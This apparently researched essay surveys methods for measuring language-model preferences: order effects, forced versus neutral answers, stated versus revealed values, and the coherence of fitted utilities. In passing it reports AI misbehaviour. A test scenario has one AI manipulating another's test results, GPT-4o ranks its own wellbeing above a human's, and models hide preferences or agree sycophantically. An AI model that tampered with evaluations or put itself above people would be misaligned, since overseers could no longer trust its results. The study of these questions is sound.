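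In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues looked for unstated leanings in the models. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, to give 600 pairs. The five models then rated the letters under several variations of the task. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on the choice between long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on attitudes to hierarchy. Changing the number of points on the rating scale had effects between 0.03 and 0.09. So some leanings may vary far more than others in the same models, and an investigator has to check the specific leaning being studied. Asking for reasons may also be a relevant change to the task, because it gives the model more text to base its rating on.

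### How far current models still fail

In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four recent models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. The study covered all 496 pairs of 32 qualities, in both orders and under eight versions of the question, with reasoning turned off. In the table, a position bias of 1 means that a model always chooses the option in the same position.

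| Model | Position bias | Pairs whose winner changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.07 | 18.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.11 | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.36 | 43.8% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 0.45 | 46.2% |

Yazan asked each version of a question only once per order, so some of the changes could be sampling noise. A model that chooses one quality 90% of the time, whichever position it is in, would still give different answers in two conversations 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Noise could explain most of the changes for GPT-5.6-Terra, but it doesn't explain Claude-Sonnet-5's changes well, because that model's answers leaned heavily toward one position.

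The overall rankings were much more stable than the individual choices. Yazan tested 384 possible shifts in a quality's score between versions of the question and found 26 that were statistically significant. Sixteen appeared when the update was for another AI assistant instead of the model itself. For example, pride won 17.7% of its comparisons with Claude-Sonnet-5 when the update was for the model itself and 37.1% when it was for another assistant. These shifts aren't necessarily inconsistent, because choosing for another assistant is arguably a different question.

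The decision models' results varied more widely. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues swapped two of the three options in a set of questions about social groups, the model Von never changed its answer, because its design makes it insensitive to the order of options. The untuned Qwen3.5-0.8B changed its answer in up to 72.6% of cases, depending on the category. Repeating the questions in a different sequence changed only 0.52% of decisions overall, so noise can't explain the changes. Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer more often with reasoning on (40% to 67% of cases) than with it off (18% to 27%).

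A position effect can also reverse within one model when the form of the answer changes. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models that change their answers to agree with users, found fairly little sensitivity to order. In 82.7% of combinations of model and question, the model gave the same answer in all 33 samples, which included both orders. But gpt-5-mini leaned toward the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view freely, and toward the last by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no, so an investigator can't measure a model's position effect once and subtract it from every later result.

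Order effects also complicate comparisons between stages of training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinionated text and measured how much they agreed with various statements. Reversing the order of the answer options usually reversed the direction in which agreement changed with the mixture. A researcher who tested only one order could have concluded that training moved the models' values in the opposite direction from what the other order showed.

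Some instruments still use a single order. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the cultural values of 20 models with scenarios that offer two options, and scored each model by how often it chose one pole of a value, such as secular over sacred. An automatic check could identify that pole in 141 scenarios, and it was the second option in 129 of them. A model that tends to name the second option would therefore get a high score whatever its values. Didenko and colleagues found no substantial order effects in a pilot, but the pilot's records lack details such as the sample size. The team plans to repeat part of the study in both orders.

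Some evidence points the other way. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes earlier work in which models' rankings of outcomes stayed coherent after translation into seven languages and changes to phrasing, labels and capitalization. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that when models traded price against comfort, larger models showed less order bias than small ones, though they still showed some. Together with Yazan's results, these findings suggest that averages over many balanced comparisons can be fairly stable even when single answers aren't. The claim about metaphors and temperatures concerns a single comparison, so it needs to be tested separately.

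### The objection that people fail these tests too

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that survey researchers had documented order effects in people by the 1980s, with respondents favouring the first or last option depending on the task. If such effects ruled out preferences, hardly anyone would have preferences. So it seems wrong to require that order and wording have no effect at all on a model's answers.

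But the comparison with people doesn't excuse every failure. In the disease experiment, 72% chose the first programme under one description and 22% under the other, so it's sensible to conclude that people's choice depends on the description, not that they simply prefer the first programme. The same standard should apply to a model whose answer reverses with the order.

Changing the task also seems to shift models' answers more than people's. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using 12 versions of the task. Some versions, for instance, showed tweets singly and others in groups of six. Across versions, the share of tweets that the models labeled offensive or hateful had a standard deviation of 5.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For people who labeled the same tweets under five versions,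 it was 2.7 to 3.3 points. The two sets of versions differed, so the comparison is only rough. Each model usually gave the same labels when it repeated the same version, so repetition alone would not have revealed this sensitivity.

Models may also fail in a different way from people. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison of 56 models with human samples on 29 psychological questionnaires. People who agreed more with a set of statements tended to agree less with opposite statements, but models that agreed more with one set tended to agree more with the other too, which suggests a habit of agreeing rather than an underlying trait. This habit accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation in people's answers and 81% to 90% in models'. An answer to one version of a question is therefore usually better evidence of how the respondent would answer another version when the respondent is a person than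 when it is a model.

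## Forced choice, neutral options and open answers

Every wording in the invented example above made the model name one of the two tasks. None let it answer that it had no preference, that the choice depended on something, or that it would rather not say. An investigator should therefore compare these forced choices with questions that add a neutral option, such as "no preference", and with open questions, which the model answers in its own words.

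Forced choice is common in preference research. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), for example, asks which of two states of the world a model would prefer and tells it to respond with only "A" or "B". Every reply then counts for one side, so the results are easy to compare across models and to turn into a ranking.

Forcing a choice also draws answers from models that would otherwise hedge. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". When the prompt listed these answers but didn't require one, four of the models never gave a valid answer. Even the most compliant model failed to give one for about a quarter of the propositions.

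### How forcing turns indifference into a verdict

The price of this convenience is that indifference, uncertainty and refusal all come out looking like a choice. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, had models answer as a user who either liked or disliked risk. One question asked which of two phone cases this user would take, a vivid tangerine one or a muted pewter one. If the prompt states that the user has no leaning in color, the answer shouldn't depend on the user's attitude to risk. (As with the identical tins, the split needn't be even.)

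In 38% to 76% of 477 scenarios of this kind, depending on the model, reversing the first trait moved the unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points, even though the prompt said the user was indifferent. When the prompt gave the user a definite preference, this happened in at most 3.6% of scenarios. The models could correctly report that the user had no preference, but an irrelevant detail still affected their forced choices. The users were simulated, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about choices a model makes as itself.

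*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when models can decline to choose. Ten open-weight models chose between social groups, or between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped statements. They first had to pick a side, and then could also pick "Prefer not to answer". In the table, a model's lean is the difference between the two sides' shares of the answers that chose a side.

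| Test | Neutral answers, lowest to highest model | Models whose lean changed by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 0.4–19.6% | 1 of 10 |
| RedditBias | 0.5–43.6% | 4 of 10 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | 0–84.0% | 3 of 10 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | 38.4–98.0% | 6 of 10 |
| BBQ | 80.5–99.7% | 9 of 10 |

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the neutral option makes little difference, because when models still pick a side, they lean much as they did when forced to. This fits StereoSet well but not BBQ, where the lean shrank in nine of the ten models. For Qwen3.6-35B it fell from 34 points to 5, so nearly all of that model's forced lean on BBQ must have come from questions it would have declined to answer given a neutral option.

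As with the leisure activities, picks that models describe as random may not be random. When models said they were choosing at random on StereoSet, they chose the same side again 59% to 82% of the time after the options swapped places, depending on the model. Random choices would have matched 50% of the time.

Asking about one option at a time can instead miss a preference. On RedditBias, one version of Llama 70B had a lean of 82 points when it compared two statements but only 9 when it answered yes or no about each. A model that would accept either task will answer yes to both, even if it prefers one.

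### Mind the Gap

The question format can also affect whether a model's stated values seem to match its choices. The main comparison uses a test from Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* They took 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and care, from Anthropic and OpenAI's published principles. To get a stated ranking, they asked models which of two values mattered more, using every pair in both orders and five wordings, or 1,200 questions in total.

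The revealed ranking came from AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing it would halt clinical trials that are helping terminal patients. A language model identified the values behind each action. Chiu and colleagues then calculated Elo ratings by counting each choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. These choices are "revealed" only in a weak sense, because the model selects an action in a hypothetical scenario and doesn't carry it out.

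Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1. With 16 values, the formula simplifies to 1 − Σd²/680.

Chiu and colleagues compared how models ranked 16 values when asked directly with how they ranked them in dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas, which alone lowers each correlation by about 0.25 (13²/680). Two random rankings of 16 values have a correlation between −0.5 and 0.5 about 95% of the time, so these results are better read as no clear relationship than as a reversal.

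In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this mismatch came from forcing the models to choose. They tested 24 models at temperature 0 and added "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as possible answers, first to the stated-preference questions and then to the dilemmas as well.

| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
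| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of answers to the stated questions were neutral. In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly chose an action, while versions of Mistral's 8B model were neutral in nearly every scenario.

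Mahajan and colleagues argue that neutral answers filter out weak comparisons, so the stated ranking reflects only the preferences a model expresses when it could have answered neutrally. This is plausible, but part of the large rise from 0.2 to 0.7 could come from a change in wording if the forced baseline kept Chiu and colleagues' older questions. Some of those don't mention a conflict between the two values, while the new questions all ask which value should take priority when they conflict.

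The fall to zero is harder to interpret, because Mahajan and colleagues excluded all neutral answers from the rankings. Each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 stated questions. If 95% of answers are neutral, only 60 decisive answers remain, an average of 7.5 per value. A value that wins its only decisive comparison has a win rate of 100% and ranks above one that wins 140 out of 150. The same problem affects the dilemmas when most answers are neutral. A correlation near zero might then mean that the model's stated values don't guide its choices, or only that too few choices remain to measure the link.

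Leaving out neutral answers also hides the most important result for a model that is truly indifferent. Mahajan and colleagues excluded these answers because they would produce many ties, making it hard to rank 16 values. But if a model treats ten of the values as equal, the correct ranking has those ten tied. The researchers do report the share of neutral answers separately, which is useful to check before the correlation. They also left out models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, for which a ranking makes the least sense.

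In a further test, they instructed each model to follow its own stated ranking in the dilemmas. This did not reliably raise the correlation, and for the Claude models the correlation fell. Models may follow such instructions poorly. The ranking calculated from the dilemmas may also be a rough measure of what a model puts first, because each action can represent several values at once.

### Written answers and the Political Compass

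Open questions resemble ordinary use more closely, since people seldom give a chatbot a multiple-choice survey. Röttger and colleagues compared the two formats with GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model. In the open version, the models wrote texts such as a blog post giving their opinion of a proposition. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in the open one on 19 of the 62 propositions, and the Mistral model did so on 23. Neither model changed in the other direction on any proposition.

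Both versions told the model to take a side, so the difference came from having it write an answer, not from letting it stay neutral. Every change went from agreement to disagreement, which suggests a habit, such as agreeing with a proposition when "agree" is on the list. Röttger and colleagues found that the written answers were generally more right-leaning and libertarian, but that shift might only reflect which propositions the models had stopped agreeing with.

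In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) checked for such habits. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and an established values survey, and added a reworded and a politically opposite version of each. A model that agreed with both a statement and its opposite would not count as biased. They collected 88,110 answers from 11 models, most of them free text, and trained a classifier to label each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. Models tuned to follow instructions leaned left, but the Political Compass Test exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5.

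Faulborn and colleagues kept neutral answers in the calculation. For statements from one side of politics, their measure is

bias = (A − D) / (A + D + N)

where A, D and N are the numbers of answers that agree, disagree and are neutral. With 30, 10 and 60 answers, the bias is 0.2. Dropping the neutral answers, as Mahajan and colleagues did, would raise it to 0.5.

Open answers also need a coder, whether a person or a program, and coders make mistakes. Faulborn and colleagues' classifier was accurate only after they discarded the third of the data it was least confident about. If hedged answers are harder to classify, discarding those data will make models look more decisive than they are. Random errors, by contrast, can make a strong lean look moderate. Suppose a model names the metaphors in 90% of its open answers, but the coder records the wrong task 20% of the time. The recorded share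 will be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%.

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) combined the formats in *Whose Side Are You On?*. Nine models answered five multiple-choice questions about each of 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. The options included "neutral" and "not sure". The models also wrote a reply to each post and a comment to accompany a repost. Another language model judged the stance of these texts. When checked on 35 replies and 35 comments, it judged 31 replies and 28 comments correctly. Because the sample was small, its true accuracy on comments could be from about 64% to 90%.

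Osman and colleagues excluded a post from a model's results if the model supported it in one format and opposed it in another, or if no two formats gave the same stance. This protects the results from artifacts of any single format. But the remaining stances are consistent because the rule selected them for consistency, so anyone who uses it should report how many cases it removed.

### What "Depends" could mean

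A "Depends" answer may mean that the model has no general preference. It might value the options equally, or its choice might vary with details that the question leaves out. Such variation would be reasonable when the choice is between privacy and care, since few people would always put the same one first. But the model might also favour one option and have learned during training not to state it.

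Developers train models to avoid giving opinions on some subjects. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company rewards through reinforcement learning, including discussing subjects such as abortion and gun control "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an automated test that counts it as bias when a model presents political opinions as its own. The test also penalizes unjustified refusals, so a model scores best by discussing the subject fully without taking a side.

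An open question can therefore measure this training instead of a preference. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, dealt with this by analysing avoidance and leaning separately. For the two tasks, the idea is

P(names metaphors) = P(names a task) × P(metaphors | names a task)

Training a model to be neutral could lower the first factor without changing the second. Wachter and colleagues found that untuned versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model often avoided political questions rather than showing a bias. They also argue that a middle answer such as "maybe" isn't the same as declining to answer, because people who choose it may mean different things.

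Several observations could separate an absence of preference from reticence:

- **Forced choices on the same pairs.** If the model has no preference, its forced choices should follow the order, the wording or irrelevant context, or switch when the other option comes with a small benefit. If it is reticent, they should favour the same option throughout and resist the small benefit. Mahajan and colleagues have asked about the same pairs of values with and without neutral answers, so part of this check would need no new data.
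- **The subject.** Trained reticence should be strongest on the subjects that developers target. The trait about abortion and gun control begins by saying that the model is generally happy to offer opinions, so this training gives it little reason to avoid choosing between metaphors and temperatures.
- **Permission.** Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes balance on controversial topics as a default that businesses using the model can turn off. If a prompt says that personal opinions are welcome, a reticent model should name an option more often. The investigator should try the same prompt with two identical tasks, because a model might treat permission as a request for a verdict.
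- **Earlier versions.** If neutral answers become common only after a stage of training that rewards them, reticence is more likely, although training can also remove a preference.

The existing evidence suggests that models sometimes withhold a preference and sometimes lack one. Röttger and colleagues examined 100 of the invalid answers to the Political Compass Test. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, yet 22 gave arguments for only one side, which looks more like reticence than indifference. For abstract pairs of values, it seems at least as likely that the model has no general preference, because the right choice often depends on the situation.

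### Asking in all three formats

To apply this to the metaphors and the temperatures, the investigator can ask in each format, using a new conversation each time:

1. Ask openly which task the model would like to do, if either. Fix the rule for coding the answers beforehand and check the coder against a sample labelled by hand.
2. Offer the two tasks with separate answers for "no preference", "it depends" and "prefer not to say". Change the order of the tasks and the position of the neutral answers.
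3. Force a choice, again in both orders.

Starting with the open question keeps the forced result from influencing how the investigator codes ambiguous replies.

Comparing the last two steps gives an estimate of what the neutral answers concealed. Let m be the share of answers that name the metaphors when neutral answers are available, u the share that are neutral, and F the share that name the metaphors when forced. If forcing affects only the conversations that would otherwise have ended in a neutral answer, the share of those that go to the metaphors is

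s = (F − m) / u

Suppose 60% of answers name the metaphors, 7% name the conversions and 33% are neutral, and the forced share is 90%. Then s is 0.30/0.33, or 91%. The model's lean in the neutral conversations is therefore about the same as in the decisive ones, which split 60 to 7. If the forced share were 76.5%, s would be 50%, as we would expect if the model had no lean in the neutral conversations. With 100 answers in each format, the 91% estimate has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. If s is clearly below 0% or above 100%, the assumption is wrong, and the format has changed the decisive answers too.

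The table gives invented results, in percentages for metaphors, conversions and neither.

| Open question | With neutral answers | Forced choice | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 / 9 / 12 | 77 / 8 / 15 | 90 / 10 in both orders | A preference that doesn't depend on the answer format |
| 4 / 1 / 95 | 5 / 1 / 94 | 90 / 10 in one order, 12 / 88 in the other | Indifference, with a habit of choosing by position |
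| 4 / 1 / 95 | 5 / 1 / 94 | 90 / 10 in both orders | Reticence, or a regular way of breaking ties |
| 75 / 8 / 17 | 10 / 1 / 89 | 90 / 10 in both orders | A preference, with neutral answers that attract the model for other reasons |
| 15 / 70 / 15 | 55 / 30 / 15 | 90 / 10 in both orders | A framing artifact of answer format |

The third pattern needs the most care, because a preference would produce the same forced result. If offering ten cents for the conversions reverses the forced choice, the model was probably only breaking a tie. If the model still chooses the metaphors, and also names them more often when the prompt says opinions are welcome, reticence is the better explanation. Free-time writing experiments, which let a model choose what to write about, can provide further evidence without asking for an opinion.

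In the fourth pattern, the model readily names the metaphors unless the prompt offers a neutral answer. It may have learned that "it depends" is a safe answer to multiple-choice questions. Rewording the neutral answers, or offering only one of them, would show how much these options themselves influence the model's choice.

The last pattern resembles the reversals on the Political Compass Test. The investigator can still report that the model names the metaphors when forced to choose and the conversions when it answers freely. The open answers probably predict better what the model will do in ordinary conversations.

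## Fitting a utility function and testing its coherence

Even if the model picks the metaphors task in either order, under several wordings and in every answer format, this could still be a habit tied to one pair of tasks. If the model has a preference, its choices between other tasks should be consistent with this one. The next check is to ask about many pairs and see whether placing the tasks on a single scale predicts the answers. Economists call an option's position on such a scale its utility. Neither "utility" nor "preference" implies pleasure here.

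### From pairs to a scale

Two statistical models are in common use. In the older one, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, an option's utility varies from one choice to the next. Each time, it is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the chooser takes the option with the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

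where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The Bradley–Terry model, familiar from reward models, gives each option a single score θ:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(θᵧ − θₓ))

The log-odds of choosing x are then simply θₓ − θᵧ.

Suppose the investigator adds a third task, writing limericks. The model chooses metaphors over conversions 90% of the time and metaphors over limericks 75% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, metaphors are 2.2 above conversions and 1.1 above limericks. Limericks must therefore be 1.1 above conversions, so the model should choose limericks over conversions 75% of the time. Thurstone's model with equal variances gives almost the same prediction, 73%.

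The investigator can now test held-out prediction by asking about limericks and conversions, a pair not used in the fit. If limericks win about 75% of the time, one scale describes all three choices. If they win only 40% of the time, the scale has limericks and conversions in the wrong order, although the choices still form a consistent ranking, with metaphors first, then conversions, then limericks.

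A cycle is a more serious failure. If metaphors beat conversions, conversions beat limericks, and limericks beat metaphors, no set of utilities can reproduce the choices, because the three differences in utility would all have to be positive and still add up to zero. Twelve tasks give 66 pairs and 220 triples. If a coin toss decided every pair, a quarter of the triples, or 55, would be cycles on average, so finding only two or three is evidence that the choices are more consistent than chance.

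Measuring preferences in dollars allows a stricter test. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) had models judge flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms for a person who had described what they wanted. If one flight is worth $40 more than a second, and the second $30 more than a third, the first has to be worth $70 more than the third. The models' judgments did not fit a single dollar scale. Even if they had, the scale might not have matched what the person wanted.

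### Every sampled token fits a random utility model

In a random utility model, such as Thurstone's, the chooser takes the option with the highest noisy utility. Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a language model answering with a single token always fits a random utility model exactly.

Take each token's score u, add random noise multiplied by the temperature T, and output the token with the highest total. Let the noise follow a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below e is exp(−exp(−e)). If token i's noise is e, it beats token j whenever j's noise is below (uᵢ − uⱼ)/T + e. Multiplying these probabilities over all the other tokens and averaging over every possible e gives an integral, which the substitution t = exp(−e) reduces to

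∫₀^∞ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K, with K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/T)

And 1/K equals exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T), the ordinary rule for turning scores into probabilities.

The proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so it holds for a model that always names the first option, and even for an untrained network with random parameters. The utilities also belong to the tokens "A" and "B" in one prompt, not to metaphors and conversions. Within that prompt they can't form a cycle, because any list of numbers can be put in order.

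So a utility function that fits a model's answers to one question is no evidence of a preference. The evidence has to come from comparing prompts, to see whether the gap between the metaphor and conversion tasks stays the same when we swap their labels, compare each with a third task, or add a worse option. Buchanan and Foster treat these as separate empirical questions for this reason.

### Utility Engineering

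In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) concluded that language models have coherent value systems, which emerge as models become more capable. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. In forced-choice questions, they gave 18 open-source and five proprietary models two outcomes at a time, described as observations about the state of the world, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?"

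From the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, they chose about 9,000 that were likely to be informative. They asked about each chosen pair 20 times, ten in each order, and fitted Thurstone's model to the results. The model has roughly 1,000 free parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome, so its accuracy on held-out pairs matters more than its accuracy on the pairs used to fit it.

Held-out accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Cycles became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. The conference version of *Utility Engineering* adds a comparison with coin tosses. The fitted utilities predicted the favoured outcome in 92.0% of held-out pairs for GPT-4o and 50.3% for the coin. GPT-4o's average confidence, meaning the share of answers that went to the favoured outcome, was 90.3%, against 58.7%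 for the coin. (The coin's figure is above 50% because 20 tosses seldom split evenly.)

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports similar results for seven newer models, with utilities fitted in four domains, including countries and policies. Held-out accuracy averaged 94.4% and never fell below 88.9%, although the paper casts doubt on whether these utilities motivate behaviour.

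Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the scale extends to gambles. A model satisfies the expected utility property if, for example, its utility for a 50% chance of $100 is about halfway between its utilities for $100 and for nothing. More capable models came closer to satisfying it. In larger models, a simple calculation on their internal activity could also predict the utilities, which makes it harder to dismiss them as a product of the fitting procedure.

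Coherence could also rise with capability because more capable models understand the outcomes better and follow the instructions more reliably, rather than because values are emerging. These models would presumably also rank cities by population more consistently, a task that doesn't depend on their values.

### The exchange rates

The claims that attracted concern were about trade-offs. For each good X, such as lives in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity N and fitted the curve

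U(N) = a ln N + b

Setting two utility curves equal gives an exchange rate. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people more than another's.

An exchange rate can look extreme even when the model chooses one good only slightly more often than the other. If two goods have the same slope a, the rate between them is exp(gap / a), where the gap is the difference in utility between equal quantities of the two goods. The invented figures below show three ways to get a rate of ten to one when the noise in the difference between two utilities has a standard deviation of 1.

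| Slope a | How often the model chooses twice as many lives | How often it chooses the Japanese life over one American life | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 59% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 10 to 1 |
| 1 | 76% | 99% | 10 to 1 |

In the first row, the model barely responds to the number of lives, so only a huge number can offset a slight lean toward Japan. A lean of 59 to 41 might only reflect how the model breaks ties. Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithmic curve often fitted very well, but a good fit is possible at any slope. An investigator who reports an exchange rate should also report the slope and the original choice frequencies.

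The prompt's reference to an "implied" state of the world adds another uncertainty, because a model may respond to whatever else an outcome suggests about a country as well as to the lives it mentions.

### Objections to the fitted utilities

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar object that representations of this kind are easy to construct, citing the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs's argument that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices. Taken literally, his claim is too strong, since no utility function can reproduce a cycle, and the coin-toss baseline shows that a fit can fail on held-out pairs. The baseline is also a good answer to the suspicion that the choices are noise.

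It is a weaker answer to their main point, that all the tests used one fixed list of outcomes. A model that values some feature of an outcome should also respond sensibly when that feature becomes stronger or weaker. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* also questions whether rankings and exchange rates belong to the model at all if they shift with the deployment setting.

### The ladder test

Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. Only the quality or intensity of one feature could change, so a poor generator could become an excellent one, but one generator could not become five. Of the 146 resulting ladders, 100 remained after human reviewers checked them and GPT-5.5 confirmed the order of their steps.

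Each model then compared all seven steps of every ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. That gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's outcome over one statement as the outcome improved. A coherent chooser's curve should never fall. If it did, the chooser would prefer A to B and an improved A to A, but would also prefer B to the improved A.

The main score, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that never fall. The table shows it for five models, next to two looser measures.

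| Model | Reasoning | Curves that never fall | Fit of the closest curve without reversals (R²) | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | off | 25.3% | 0.853 | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | on | 58.2% | 0.928 | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | off | 54.1% | 0.932 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | on | 74.3% | 0.962 | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 41.3% | 0.880 | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | on | 58.6% | 0.914 | 66.3% |
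| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 76.0% | 0.930 | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | 80.1% | 0.955 | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 base | off | 10.1% | 0.964 | 87.4% |

When Ajayi and colleagues had the models directly compare two steps of the same ladder, GPT-5.4 without reasoning chose the version intended to be better 99.0% of the time, yet 58.7% of its curves fell at some point.

The failure rate overstates how irregular the curves are, because a single small dip is enough to fail one. A curve that rises from 10% to 90% but slips from 50% to 48% in the middle fails, just like one that zigzags. Each curve has six steps, so if every step had an independent 10% chance of a trivial dip, only 53% of curves would pass (0.9⁶). Nearly 90% of GLM-4.5 base's curves fail, for example, even though they are very close to smooth ones. Ajayi and colleagues scored this model from its exact probabilities, which almost never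 tie, so even a tiny dip counted.

The looser measures show that the models did respond to the ladders. On average, 77.2% of curves had a statistically significant trend. A regression also used the step number to predict held-out choices. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome and one in which it didn't, the regression ranked them correctly 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the step numbers were randomly shuffled.

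Strict monotonicity can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model whose answers were the same at every step of the ladders would score 100%. Opus 4.6 had the highest score but the fewest significant trends, and its average curves were notably flat. A flat curve doesn't test whether the model keeps the steps in order, though it isn't necessarily a fault, since the fixed statement might be better or worse than every step.

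This complicates the finding that reasoning improves coherence. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised strict monotonicity by 17 to 33 percentage points but also reduced the share of curves with a trend. Some of the gain may come from curves that lost their trend. Scoring only curves with a trend would settle this.

Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that coherence rises with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0%. This is evidence against the pattern in *Utility Engineering*, although the two studies measured different things and the GPT-5.4 models are only one family. Ajayi and colleagues' comparison of topics is less secure because it rests on few ladders. With reasoning on, average monotonicity was 89% across four ladders about life and species and 39% across three about personal freedom.

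Some reversals could also occur because the options are hard to compare, rather than because the model's values are confused. If a model finds a tax reform and a personal success incomparable, it may pick arbitrarily each time the reform improves a little, so it may choose the reform and then reject a better version of it. The test therefore shows that the models lack a precise ranking of everything, as most people do, but not that they lack preferences. The high predictive accuracy suggests that they have rough ones.

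### Stable order, unstable strength

Buchanan and Foster tested coherence in a narrower setting, where they controlled every feature of the options. Twelve models, all answering without reasoning, chose between investment portfolios described only by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. They scored coherence from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning full compliance.

| Requirement | Scores, lowest to highest model |
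|---|---|
| Choose a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Pass through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
| Avoid cycles | 0.857–1.000 |
| Treat two identical portfolios alike | 0.000–0.836 |
| Keep the odds between two portfolios when a worse third one appears | 0.122–0.920 |

The order of the portfolios thus stayed largely the same, but the strength of the choice changed. The score in the last row is 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in log-odds between the original two portfolios. The lowest score, for Gemma 4, corresponds to a change of about 2.7, enough to turn an even split into 94–6. A 99–1 split would still be at least 87–13, so the same portfolio would win. The added portfolio had a lower return and higher risk than both of the others, so it gave no reason for the choice between them to change.

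Position had an even larger effect. When both labels described the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models gave one label more than 95% of the answers on average. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does no economic harm, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. They find that the bias matters only when the options are nearly identical. But the high scores for order come from log-odds averaged over both positions, while someone who asks a model for advice usually asks once and gets an answer without that averaging.

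Within these limits, a simple utility function described the choices well:

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ is the standard deviation, both in percent, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, but β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 8% with a standard deviation of 20%. Qwen's utilities are 4.6 and 6.6, so it favours the second. Ministral's are 3.6 and 2.7, so it favours the first. A difference like this is better evidence of a preference than a good fit alone, because it predicts which new pairs of portfolios the two models will disagree about.

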